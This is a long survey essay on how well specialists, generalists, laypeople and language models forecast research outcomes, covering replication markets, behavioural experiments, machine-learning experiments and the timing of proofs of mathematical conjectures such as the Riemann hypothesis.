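Two teams collected human forecasts on about 3,000 papers. Replication Markets used surveys and trading, while repliCATS had small groups read a paper, make private estimates, compare their reasons and estimate again. Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, scored both teams against 37 replications. Replication Markets got 73% right and repliCATS 68%. Both had an AUC of 0.76, which means that if you paired a claim that replicated with one that failed, the one that replicated would have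 the higher forecast about three times out of four. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78% for the two teams because it uses each team's best-performing measure.

With only 37 outcomes, the 73% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. It matches the pooled figure but doesn't settle Twardy's argument about feedback, because Replication Markets collected its forecasts in 2019 and 2020, before the replications were complete. In another SCORE paper, *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine predictions with the replication results and found a less encouraging median correlation of 0.23.

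Before SCORE's main forecasting began, Gordon, Viganola and colleagues (2020), in *Are replication rates the same across academic fields*, asked 226 people, 80% of them academics, what share of SCORE's replications would succeed. The average answer was 49%, almost exactly the rate Tyner and colleagues later found. But earlier projects had already found about that rate, so respondents could have looked it up.

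The respondents did worse where they went beyond the known base rate. They expected economics to do best (58%) and education and psychology to do worst (42% each). In the SCORE sample, education had the highest replication rate (63%) and economics the lowest (43%). Respondents also expected rates to rise from 43% for papers from 2009–2010 to 55% for those from 2017–2018, but Tyner and colleagues found no significant trend by year. The differences between fields could also be due to chance, so the respondents' ranking may not have been backwards, but it didn't improve their forecasts.

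People with an interest in economics predicted a higher replication rate for that field than everyone else did, and no other field had such a gap. The outsiders were closer to the eventual figure of 43%, although that is a rough estimate from a few dozen papers. Most of these outsiders were researchers in neighbouring fields, not generalists.

### Algorithms, alone and alongside people

SCORE also paid three teams to build automated predictors. *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability* (Rajtmajer et al., 2026) reports that the three systems roughly matched the spread of human judgements but could not distinguish claims that replicated from those that did not.

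Later systems improved. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* describes a public contest that the Center for Open Science opened in 2025. In the first round, no team beat the Brier score of 0.25 that comes from always saying 50%, and the median accuracy was 51%. In the second round, accuracy rose to 63%. The third round moved to health research, with 41 completed replications, and *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* reports that 8 of 15 teams beat the 0.25 baseline. The teams had learned from earlier rounds in which 52% and 55% of claims replicated, but only 46% of the health claims did. This may explain part of the decline in the third round, and it illustrates the risk of applying one field's base rate to another.

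Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026) combined algorithms with people in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*. In April 2023, 97 researchers traded against software agents in 12-hour markets on 30 SCORE claims, five from each of six fields. The team had trained the agents on 402 earlier replications, and described each paper to them through 41 features such as its statistics, authors and journal. Each agent represented an earlier paper and bought "will replicate" or "will not replicate" contracts when a new paper resembled it.

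Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that these hybrid markets mostly match or beat the agents alone, but their published prices support only a modest version of that conclusion. The agents alone priced all 30 claims between 61% and 76%, so they predicted that every claim would replicate and were right 17 times. The hybrid markets were right 16 times. The Brier scores calculated from these prices are 0.249 for the agents and 0.246 for the hybrid markets, both barely better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% for every claim.

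For 15 claims in economics, sociology and psychology, the team also ran markets with people alone. These markets scored 0.244, and the hybrid markets scored 0.258 on the same claims. Fifteen claims are too few to rank the methods, but the results show no sign that the agents contributed anything the researchers lacked.

### Laypeople and beginners

The market studies provide little evidence about generalists, even though Replication Markets invited students and "any other interested parties" in a call that Statistical Modeling reprinted in *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019). Chandrashekar and colleagues think the effort their study required discouraged people without relevant expertise from joining.

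Suzanne Hoogeveen, Alexandra Sarafoglou and Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, psychologists at the University of Amsterdam, asked 233 laypeople to judge, yes or no, whether 27 studies would replicate. The participants came from an online work platform, social media and a first-year psychology course. The studies came from Many Labs 2 and the *Nature* and *Science* project. An interview with two of the psychologists appears in Social Science Space's *What does it mean if the public is decent at predicting replication* (2020).

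The information the participants received matters more than who they were. All of them read a short, plain-language description of each study, which the researchers had prepared. People who saw only the description were correct in 59% of their judgements. A second group also saw the Bayes factor, which measures how much more likely the data are if the effect exists than if it does not, and a verbal label for it, such as "moderate evidence" for a factor of 4.6. This group was correct in 67% of its judgements.

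Laypeople have some sense of which findings are implausible, and they do better when told how strong the evidence is. But the Bayes factor, like the p-value, is calculated from the original study's data, so a rule that predicted success above some threshold would use the same information without any laypeople. The 59% is therefore the better estimate of laypeople's own ability to predict replication, and even that relied on a specialist to turn a technical paper into a readable paragraph.

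Researchers did better than the laypeople on the two projects that those 27 studies came from. Across all 45 findings, the markets were right 80% of the time and the surveys 76%. The comparison is a little unfair to the laypeople, because the markets and surveys pooled many people's opinions, while the 59% and 67% are for individual judgements.

Marcoci and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, gave non-specialists a harder task. The preprints (papers posted before peer review) came from the first months of a new and fast-moving subject, so they come closer than most to the conditions of an immature field. The team compared 88 "beginners" with 98 experienced participants, who had more education, more publications and better scores on a quiz about statistics and research methods. Neither group had expertise in all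 the subjects of the preprints. Participants read the paper and the claim to judge, gave a private estimate with upper and lower bounds, and revised it after seeing and discussing the estimates and reasons of the rest of their group.

Both groups judged 100 claims, and the researchers could score 29 of them against well-powered replications. Beginners classified 69% correctly and experienced participants 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nineteen of the 29 claims replicated, so someone who expected all of them to replicate would have been right 66% of the time. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.18 for beginners and 0.25 for experienced participants, but with so few claims, neither is distinguishable from zero.

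The safer conclusion is that extra training in research methods didn't help much here, not that the beginners were better forecasters. Neither group seems to have been able to reliably tell claims that would replicate from those that wouldn't. Both groups estimated the overall rate well. The experienced group expected 65% of claims to replicate and the beginners 69%, and the true rate was about 65%. A funder could have used such an estimate, but it would not have helped them choose between two preprints.

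None of these studies recruited superforecasters, so they can't show how well the most accurate generalists would do. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, may offer more direct evidence through *Transparent Replications* (2022), a set of questions about whether new psychology papers replicate.

### Specialists who were too hopeful

The clearest case of specialists forecasting badly comes from preclinical cancer research. Benjamin and colleagues (2017) asked experts to forecast the results of replications of five experiments on mice. According to Marcoci and colleagues, the team recruited people who had written papers similar to the ones being replicated. They were very senior, with an average of about 90 papers and 4,500 citations.

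None of the five experiments replicated. The experts were right 30% of the time about whether a replication would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction, and 59% of the time about whether its effect would be at least as large as the original. Someone who applied the 36% replication rate that psychologists had reported two years earlier would have correctly predicted all five failures.

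All five outcomes went the same way, so they can reveal optimism but not whether the experts could tell a weaker study from a stronger one. The experts shared an optimism that an outsider's base rate would have corrected. They had read and written papers like these for years, and published papers overwhelmingly report successes.

### What carries over to an immature field

These forecasts could be scored because the researchers agreed on a test of success, though even in these fields that agreement is partly a convention. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures of replication to the SCORE results, and the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. But one measure is dominant in practice. The analysts' own opinions of whether a study had replicated had a correlation of 0.98 with the test of statistical significance and direction, so forecasters knew what the people judging the studies would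 count as a replication.

A less settled field would struggle to agree on what counts as repeating a study. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment on American political behaviour that used Barack Obama as its stimulus. Someone repeating it today could use Obama, the current president or, in another country, that country's leader. The right choice depends on which features of the original matter for the theory. Psychologists can usually agree on that well enough to run the test, but rival schools in a less settled field may not, and the original researchers could reject a failed replication as a test of something else.

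When about half of all results fail to replicate, a good forecaster has many failures to separate from the successes, and a sceptic can cite published failure rates to justify lower confidence in a result. An immature field may have a higher or lower failure rate, but nobody will know which until researchers have repeated a fair number of its results. It also has far fewer past outcomes than the 402 on which Chakravorti and colleagues trained their agents, so a sceptic would have to guess how much to lower their confidence.

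The p-value is another advantage that may not carry over. Forecasters can use it to rank papers on subjects they know nothing about, because thousands of papers report the strength of their evidence in the same form and researchers know roughly how p-values relate to replication. There may be no equivalent number in a field whose main output is a new method, a conceptual argument or a demonstration on one system. A generalist would then have to judge the content, as the laypeople in Amsterdam did when they scored 59%.

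Forecasters also do much worse when there is no earlier result to repeat. Viganola, Buckles and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, ran markets and surveys on 22 tests from another DARPA social science programme. These tests checked whether established theories held in a new setting, so forecasters had no original experiment's sample size or p-value to look up. Marcoci and colleagues report that the markets and the surveys were each right 50% of the time.

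## Forecasts of experiments that have not yet been run

Researchers have tested forecasts of new experiments mostly in behavioural science and, since 2025, in machine learning. In several of these tests, specialists and non-specialists answered the same questions, which was rare in the replication markets.

### Pressing two keys for ten minutes

The most detailed comparison is in *Predicting Experimental Results*, by the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2017). They paid 9,861 workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online labour platform, $1 each to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately for ten minutes, scoring a point for each pair. The task had 18 versions, which differed in essentially one paragraph of instructions. Some versions paid a bonus per point, some sent money to the Red Cross, and others offered only encouragement or a promise to show workers how they ranked.

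DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics (mostly economists and psychologists), three groups of students, and 762 Mechanical Turk workers to predict the average score in 15 versions of an experiment. The forecasters first saw the average scores in three other versions: 1,521 points with no bonus, 2,029 with a bonus of one cent per 100 points, and 2,175 with ten cents per 100 points. DellaVigna and Pope had already run the experiment but did not look at the full results until the academics had finished forecasting.

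In the table below, the error is the average gap, in points, between the forecast and actual scores. The rank correlation is 1 if a forecaster puts the 15 versions in the right order, and about 0 if the forecast order is unrelated to the actual order.

| Group | Error, typical individual | Error, group's average forecast | Rank correlation, typical individual | Rank correlation, group's average forecast |
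|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 169 | 93 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| PhD students | 168 | 92 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Undergraduates | 188 | 88 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| MBA students | 198 | 101 | 0.37 | 0.71 |
| Online workers | 272 | 147 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

Academics and PhD students had the lowest error as individual forecasters, and online workers had by far the highest. Individuals in all five groups ranked the versions about equally well, and the online workers' average forecast put them in almost perfect order. Many online workers guessed too low on every version, perhaps because the on-screen sliders started at the low end. Guessing too low on everything increases the error but doesn't change the order, which is mainly what a funder choosing among 15 ideas needs. Fifteen versions are too few to show that the online workers really ranked them better than the academics did.

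The task was hard for one person working alone. Someone who forecast 1,908, the average of the three scores on the screen, for every version would have been off by 129 points. The typical academic did worse, although giving every version the same forecast does not help rank them.

Averaging the academics' forecasts solved most of this problem. The average beat 96% of the individual academics. Averaging five academics drawn at random gave an error of 114, and averaging twenty gave 99. On a typical version, 37% of academics beat the group's average, but usually not the same people each time.

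Academics with stronger credentials were not better forecasters. Full professors were slightly less accurate than assistant professors, heavily cited researchers had no advantage, and academics who had written a paper on the idea behind a version forecast it no better than those who had not. The academics had expected their most-cited colleagues to do better and PhD students to do worse.

A trial question was more useful for identifying good forecasters. One version paid four cents per 100 points, which lies between two bonuses whose results the forecasters had already seen, so a careful person could nearly work out the answer. DellaVigna and Pope used accuracy on that version, together with measures such as time spent and stated confidence, to predict who would forecast the other versions well. Groups of 20 drawn from the top fifth of students by predicted accuracy had an average error of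 76 points, and groups from the top fifth of online workers had 81, against 101 for groups of 20 academics. DellaVigna and Pope call these people "superforecasters", but a trial question in a short survey is a much less demanding test than a year of scored questions in the Good Judgment Project.

The students and online workers reached a ranking similar to the academics' without copying it, since nobody had published the academics' forecasts. But DellaVigna and Pope scored each group separately, so a funder can't learn from their results whether adding students to a panel of academics would improve its forecasts. The subject also suits outsiders, since most people know what it is like to be paid for dull work.

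### Gym visits and vaccine reminders

*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science* (Milkman, Gromet and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment on 61,293 members of an American gym chain. Thirty scientists from 15 universities designed 53 four-week programmes of messages and small rewards to get members to exercise more, and the team tested them all at the same time alongside a control condition. About 45% of the programmes raised weekly gym visits, by between 9% and 27%. The best one gave people a tiny reward for coming back after a missed workout.

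Three groups of outsiders forecast the results: laypeople, public health academics and practitioners who apply behavioural science. They failed to predict which programmes would work best, and all three groups expected effects roughly ten times too large. A forecast of no effect from any programme would have been much closer, because their forecasts missed by about nine times the true effect.

Collins (2022), in *Megastudy scepticism*, accepts that the forecasters expected too much but thinks the study cannot show that they were unable to rank the programmes. Each forecaster rated only three programmes, so each programme received just 17 forecasts from laypeople, nine from academics and five from practitioners. In one case the average forecast favoured messages saying that few Americans exercise over messages saying that many do, which contradicts most research on social norms. But no forecaster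 had rated both. (The odd ranking turned out to be correct, because the "many do" messages finished last.)

The experiment was also too small to produce a reliable ranking. Collins calculates that it could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.32 gym visits a week, while the largest effect of any programme was 0.40. Only 13 of the 53 programmes differed significantly from any other. Much of the ranking that forecasters were supposed to predict was therefore due to chance, and even someone who knew each programme's true effect would have scored badly.

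A later study by many of the same researchers, on 22 text messages encouraging vaccination, avoided most of these problems. Forecasters predicted the vaccination rate for every message and for the control group. According to Collins, the laypeople's forecasts correlated with the results at 0.6 and were about right on the average effect. The forecasts of the scientists who had designed the messages were uncorrelated with the results and underestimated the average effect by about 25%. Neither group picked the best message.

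Specialists sometimes forecast more accurately than non-specialists. For example, academics and practitioners were better than laypeople at forecasting how messages would affect mask-wearing, though every group overestimated the effects. Collins also mentions work by DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos in which academics overestimated the effects in applied trials and practitioners did not.

These results may not carry over to technical subjects. Laypeople predicting the effect of a vaccine reminder can imagine receiving it, and they are the kind of people the experiment studies, but no one can use their own reactions to predict how a change in training will affect a neural network.

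### Language models as forecasters of people

Language models are unusual generalists because their training data includes far more social science than one person could read. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans. GPT-4 simulated how many different Americans would answer after reading each version of a survey, and the differences in answers between versions were used to predict the effect. The predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. Accuracy stayed high on unpublished studies, which the model could not have seen in training.

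Ashokkumar's team published the work in *Nature* in 2026, by which time it covered 469 effects and 119,330 participants. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, thinks the results suggest that such models predict many experiments surprisingly well.

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) reports forecasts of one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, against 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 human experts. GPT-3.5, an earlier model from the same company, had a correlation of only 0.07, so one model's failure is weak evidence about how its successors will do.

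Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones in opinion polls. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that they exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some opinions look nearly universal. They could still forecast experiments well, because an experimental effect is a difference between responses to two versions, and if the simulated people are wrong by the same amount in both, the error cancels.

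Language models have also beaten specialists at predicting laboratory science, according to *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024). In its test, models and specialists had to tell a real paper's abstract from a copy whose results a language model had altered. Forecasting a new experiment is harder, because the forecaster isn't shown the true result. Even a small model gets more than 80% right on this test after some training, so the test is weak evidence about forecasting.

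### Which of two research ideas wins

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) make that criticism of the neuroscience test in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, and they designed a test whose text contains no results. A forecaster reads descriptions of two methods with the same purpose and predicts which will do better on benchmarks, the standard tests that AI researchers use to compare methods. For example, the forecaster might predict which of two ways to get past a chatbot's safety training will succeed more often.

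To build the questions, Wen and colleagues collected papers from leading AI conferences and used a language model to extract the methods each paper compared and their scores. The model also summarized each method without giving its results. They paired two methods only if the same paper had tested both, because different papers use different settings. They counted the method that did better on more benchmarks as the winner, and dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks. Sixteen students checked the pairs against the original papers over four rounds, and the share of wrong labels they found fell from 11% to 2.5%.

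This produced 1,585 test pairs, each with at least one method published after June 2024, when the training data for the main model, GPT-4.1, ends. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 further on 6,000 older pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. It picked the winner in 77% of the test pairs. Without the extra training, it was right only about half the time, even with the search tool.

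For the human comparison, they took 45 of the test pairs on five topics: alignment, reasoning, agents, long inputs, and making models more efficient. Five researchers judged the pairs on each topic, 25 people in all. About two-thirds had published on their topic and the others had read widely in it. They spent an average of nine minutes on each judgement. The introduction describes the 45 pairs as a challenging subset, and the trained model also found them harder than the rest:

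| Forecaster | Pairs right, out of 45 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five specialists | 22 | 48.9% |
| Best specialist on each topic | 27 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 | 29 | 64.4% |

The 60% figure overstates the specialists' accuracy, because Wen and colleagues chose the best person on each topic using answers to the same pairs. If five people each guessed at random on nine pairs, the average number per topic, the best of the five would get about 69% right on average. The figure is therefore no evidence that the best specialists had any skill on these questions.

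The specialists did not agree much either. Their individual answers matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but each person's vote counts towards that majority, so five people tossing coins would match their own majority 69% of the time.

With only 45 pairs, the specialists' 48.9% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 15 points. Their true accuracy on pairs like these might be 60%, and the model's lead of seven pairs could be luck. The specialists also worked fast, and might do much better with a week to think or when choosing their own projects. But the 77% on 1,585 pairs is well beyond luck, so the descriptions did contain clues about which method would win. The specialists seem to have made little use of them. Wen and colleagues found, for instance, that mathematically complex methods that did not work often misled the specialists.

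Published papers are also a biased sample of research, because methods that fail usually go unpublished. Wen and colleagues therefore tested the trained model on 33 pairs of ideas from an earlier project, in which researchers had spent about 103 hours on each idea to find out whether it worked. None of these ideas had appeared online. The model chose correctly for 21 pairs (63.6%), which is encouraging, but random guessing could plausibly do as well.

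In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of research ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on past results picked the more successful idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 without that training. The test ideas came from the same years as the training ideas, which makes the main test easier than forecasting the future.

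Generalists can be accurate by echoing specialists only if the specialists' predictions are informative. A generalist who asked the five specialists on each topic and put an 80% chance on the majority's choice would have had a Brier score of 0.35 over the 45 pairs, worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. A generalist who is accurate on questions like these must be getting the information somewhere other than the specialists' guesses.

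Wen and colleagues recruited no generalists, so their results don't show that generalists would be accurate. A generalist without their 6,000 past pairs would start in much the same position as the untrained GPT-4.1. Benchmark scores also settled all of the questions, so the alignment pairs came from the part of the field that already agrees on some measurements.

### Forecasting the size of an effect

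A choice between two methods doesn't show how much better the winner is. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked much newer models to predict the size of the difference. They started from a middling solution to each of eight past competitions on Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to build the most accurate predictive model. Three language models proposed a total of 288 changes to these solutions, wrote the code and trained the resulting models. The prompts asked for improvements in half the cases and for plausible changes that would make the solution worse in the other half.

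Bansal and colleagues then gave five language models the existing code, its score and the proposed change, and asked them to forecast the new score. After excluding failed runs, they had 269 changes. They measured each score change in standard deviations, the typical spread of results on that competition. The "variance explained" below is 1 for perfect forecasts and 0 for useless ones. The slope is the average predicted change for each unit of actual change.

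| Model | Variance explained | Right about better or worse | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21 |

Bansal and colleagues estimate that picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would capture about 70% of the gain from the best idea on the list, which would save a research group a lot of computing time. But accuracy varied widely between competitions. Opus 5.5's forecasts explained 94% of the variance in a toxic comment task and 39% in a dog breed identification task, while GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 81% down to 2%.

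The 82% probably overstates how well the models would choose among a researcher's own ideas, because those are all meant to help, while half of the ideas in the study were not. The study had no human comparison group, so it does not show whether specialists would have done better or worse.

All five models underestimated large effects. When a change moved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted about 1.2 on average. This does not mean the forecasts should have been bolder, because any uncertain forecaster will underestimate the largest results without knowing beforehand which ones they will be. The forecasts were already a little too bold. Dividing the variance explained by the slope gives the average actual change for each standard deviation predicted, which was about 0.8 for Opus 5.5 and between 0.6 and 0.75 for the other four models.

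### What past experiments add

The models in that study had no records of earlier experiments on the same task. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, measured how much such records improve forecasts, using 2,653 real experiments on training and running AI models. The main forecaster, Claude Opus 5, ranked proposed changes by how much they would help. Its rankings had an average correlation with the real ones of 0.51 without records of past experiments and 0.77 with records from the same project.

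On one of the projects, the best of 13 language models scored 0.62 without records, and the worst scored 0.64 with them. Giving a single model records helped far more than letting it reason for longer, which raised its score only from 0.61 to 0.65. If the same is true of people, a generalist with good records of past results could forecast better than a cleverer one without them.

Records from other projects helped less, raising the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73 on a different set of tests, and they could mislead. One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a method for adjusting a model's weights during training. Similar changes had mostly helped on other projects, so a statistical rule that averaged the most similar past cases predicted an improvement. But this project already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Opus 5 predicted the loss almost exactly without any records.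 Noticing this kind of difference between past cases and a new one takes some technical knowledge.

The record of past experiments need not be large. On a project about training a model to write code, 34 past experiments were enough to raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62. Even a young field could produce 34 experiments, but these 34 all changed the same starting model and used the same test to measure the result. Alignment researchers who disagree about what to measure would have to settle on a test before their experiments could form such a record.

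## Forecasts of mathematical conjectures

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians suspect is true but have not proved. Its outcome is clearer than that of most research questions, because a proof or a counterexample settles it. But nobody knows when that will happen, so a forecaster has to judge separately whether the conjecture is true and when someone will settle it. In 2026 AI systems began solving famous open problems far faster than mathematicians ever had, which severely tested forecasts of timing.

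### Whether a conjecture is true

In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains it by imagining that each number x is prime with probability 1/ln x. The hypothesis is that the real count of primes up to n differs from the count this would produce by at most roughly √n. An equivalent version is that all the "nontrivial zeros" of a certain function lie on one straight line, called the critical line.

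By December 2024, 63 people had answered the Metaculus question *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*. Their combined forecast was 92%, conditional on the question being settled by 2100. The hypothesis turned out to be true, so the forecast's Brier score is 0.006, but one outcome is hardly evidence of skill. The forecasters also had little to go on except mathematicians' opinions and the trillions of zeros that computers had already found on the critical line, which a generalist could look up but had no obvious way to improve on.

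The best record of insiders' beliefs concerns P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. The computer scientist William Gasarch has polled his field about it three times. The share who thought the answer was no (P ≠ NP) rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019, when it was 99% among the respondents who knew the problem best. The polls didn't measure how confident each respondent was. If every respondent were 70% sure that P ≠ NP, the poll would show 100%. A generalist who used the 99% as a forecast could therefore be overconfident.

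Opinion is a weaker guide for obscure problems, which few people have thought about. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined 372 results on open problems that OpenAI released in October 2026, and 78 of them (21%) were counterexamples. A generalist who knew nothing about an obscure conjecture could start by assuming about a one in five chance that it is false. This estimate is rough, because some of the 372 results may have concerned questions on which mathematicians had no favoured answer.

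### How long proofs take

A forecaster who knows no mathematics can still ask how long earlier conjectures stayed open. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal describes how AI Impacts did this with conjectures listed on Wikipedia. It recorded when each one was proposed and when, if ever, it was settled, then used a Kaplan–Meier estimator to estimate the share still open after a given number of years. This method also uses the unsolved conjectures, since one that has been open for 80 years is evidence that a wait can last at least that long.

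The resulting curve fell roughly exponentially, with a half-life of about 100 years (the fitted value was 117), so about half of all conjectures were still open a century after they were proposed. Under an exponential curve, the chance of a solution is the same every year, however old the problem is. With a half-life of 100 years, that chance is 1 − 2^(−1/100), or about 0.7% a year.

Bergal lists several biases. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone solved it, recently solved problems may be over-represented, and especially hard problems may be more famous. Few conjectures in the data are very old, so the far end of the curve is the least reliable.

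Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, raise deeper objections in response to a New Scientist estimate, based on 18 solved problems, that P versus NP had a roughly 50% chance of being solved by 2024. Leaving out unsolved problems makes conjectures seem to be solved faster than they are, so they collected 144 conjectures, 60 solved and 84 open.

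Hisano and Sornette found that the number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, roughly in line with world population. Most conjectures on any list are therefore young and can't have gone unproved for long. This makes long waits look rare, so the data can show a smooth exponential decline whatever the true pattern is. Many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to prove also seem to be missing from the list, perhaps because they never became famous. With so little data, they could not tell an exponential curve from the other shapes they tried. They concluded that mathematics had changed too much over time for the data to support a firm answer.

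They nevertheless offered a best guess, a rate of 1% a year, which gives an average wait of 100 years and a half-life of 69. From this they put the chance of a solution to P versus NP by 2024 at 41%. That is the chance over all 53 years since the problem was first stated in 1971 (1 − e^(−0.53)). By 2012, 41 of those years had already passed without a solution, so a forecast made then should cover only the remaining 12, for which the same rate gives 11%.

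Laplace's rule of succession treats past failure as evidence that a problem is hard. It starts by assuming that all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely for the yearly chance of a solution. After n years without a solution, it estimates the chance for the next year as 1/(n + 2). A 20-year-old conjecture gets 1/22, or 4.5%, and the Riemann hypothesis gets 1/169, or 0.6%, for 2026. The rule is plainly wrong for new conjectures, since it gives them a 50% chance of being solved in their first year.

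The table shows what each method would have given for the Riemann hypothesis at the start of 2026:

| Method | Chance of a solution in 2026 | Chance by the end of 2100 | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-life of 100 years | 0.7% | 41% | 2126 |
| Half-life of 117 years | 0.6% | 36% | 2143 |
| 1% a year (Hisano and Sornette) | 1.0% | 53% | 2095 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.6% | 31% | 2194 |

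The methods differ more when applied to a list of problems of different ages. Applying Laplace's rule in late 2022 to a list of 206 open conjectures gives a 90% range of 6 to 16 solutions within three years, while assuming a 100-year half-life gives about four. Both calculations treat the conjectures as independent. If one cause, such as a powerful new technique, can settle many at once, the real range is much wider.

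The rate also depends on who made the list. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website of problems posed by Paul Erdős, many of them obscure. According to Quanta Magazine (2026), 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months to August 2025, although in some cases the solution was much older and the site had only just been updated to include it. At a half-life of 100 years, it would take a list of nearly 10,000 problems to produce that many solutions, and Bloom's site has only about a thousand.

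People can forecast fairly well when a problem limited only by computing power will be solved. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told the research organisation Epoch AI in an interview that some number theorists predict the year using Moore's law, the steady growth of computing power, and that their predictions are reasonably accurate. These forecasts work because the researchers already have a method and know roughly how much computing it needs.

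### What forecasters expected in 2025

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for solving seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP. By 2025 mathematicians had solved only one of these Millennium Prize problems, the Poincaré conjecture. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey about the future of AI, asked its members to estimate the probability that AI would solve, or "substantially assist" in solving, another. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports the answers of 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public, collected between 18 August and 15 September 2025.

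The median expert gave 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Answers were similar among superforecasters, the public and each type of expert, from computer scientists to economists. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, reports 2030 medians of 20.5% for superforecasters and 20.4% for experts in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

Individual forecasts varied widely around these medians. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. For 2040, the top tenth gave at least 95% and the bottom tenth gave 10% or less. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions that allowed people to express uncertainty, about half the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between forecasters and the rest from each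 forecaster's own uncertainty.

The half-life model, which does not account for AI, is a useful comparison. Applied to the six unsolved problems from September 2025, it gives the chance that anyone would solve at least one. The third row of the table accounts for a Clay Institute rule that at least two years must pass after a solution is published before the institute accepts it.

| Forecast | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
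|---|---|---|---|
| Median LEAP expert, solved with AI | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Half-life of 100 years, solved by anyone | 9% | 20% | 47% |
| The same, with the two-year wait | 1% | 13% | 42% |
| Dan Mayland, solved with AI | 2% | 40% | 80% |

For 2027 and 2030, the median expert's forecast nearly matched a calculation from centuries of human mathematics. The match is partly a coincidence, because the experts were forecasting only solutions that involved AI, so they must have expected AI to contribute something. But some forecasters did reason from base rates. According to LEAP, many who gave low forecasts pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. This is about 0.65% per problem per year, close to the rate from a 100-year half-life.

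Dan Mayland, a professional superforecaster and a coauthor of the LEAP paper, gave only 2% for 2027 because he had read the Clay Institute's rules. Under those rules, a solution accepted by the end of 2027 would have to appear by the end of 2025. After Grigori Perelman published his proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the institute took seven years to declare that it had met the conditions. The median expert's 10% for the same date seems too high given this rule. Checking how a question will resolve is a generalist skill, and here it should improve Mayland's score, even though he had no mathematical insight that the experts lacked.

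Mayland's forecasts for 2030 and 2040 were far above the panel's. His main reason was a statement in January 2025 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Press coverage later suggested that the problem was Navier–Stokes, which concerns whether the equations for the flow of fluids always have well-behaved solutions. Mayland said his forecast depended largely on how seriously to take Hassabis. LEAP reports that many high forecasters cited the same statement, while low forecasters mostly ignored it or dismissed it as corporate talk. The Clay Institute's president said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from having anything serious to say about the problems.

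Some Metaculus users had been more optimistic even earlier. In January 2025, 182 forecasters collectively gave a 58% chance on *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* The half-life model gives 12% for those three years. In December 2024, 225 forecasters gave 40% on *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* If the two forecasts are independent, they imply a 23% chance that AI would solve one before 2028, more than twice the LEAP median.

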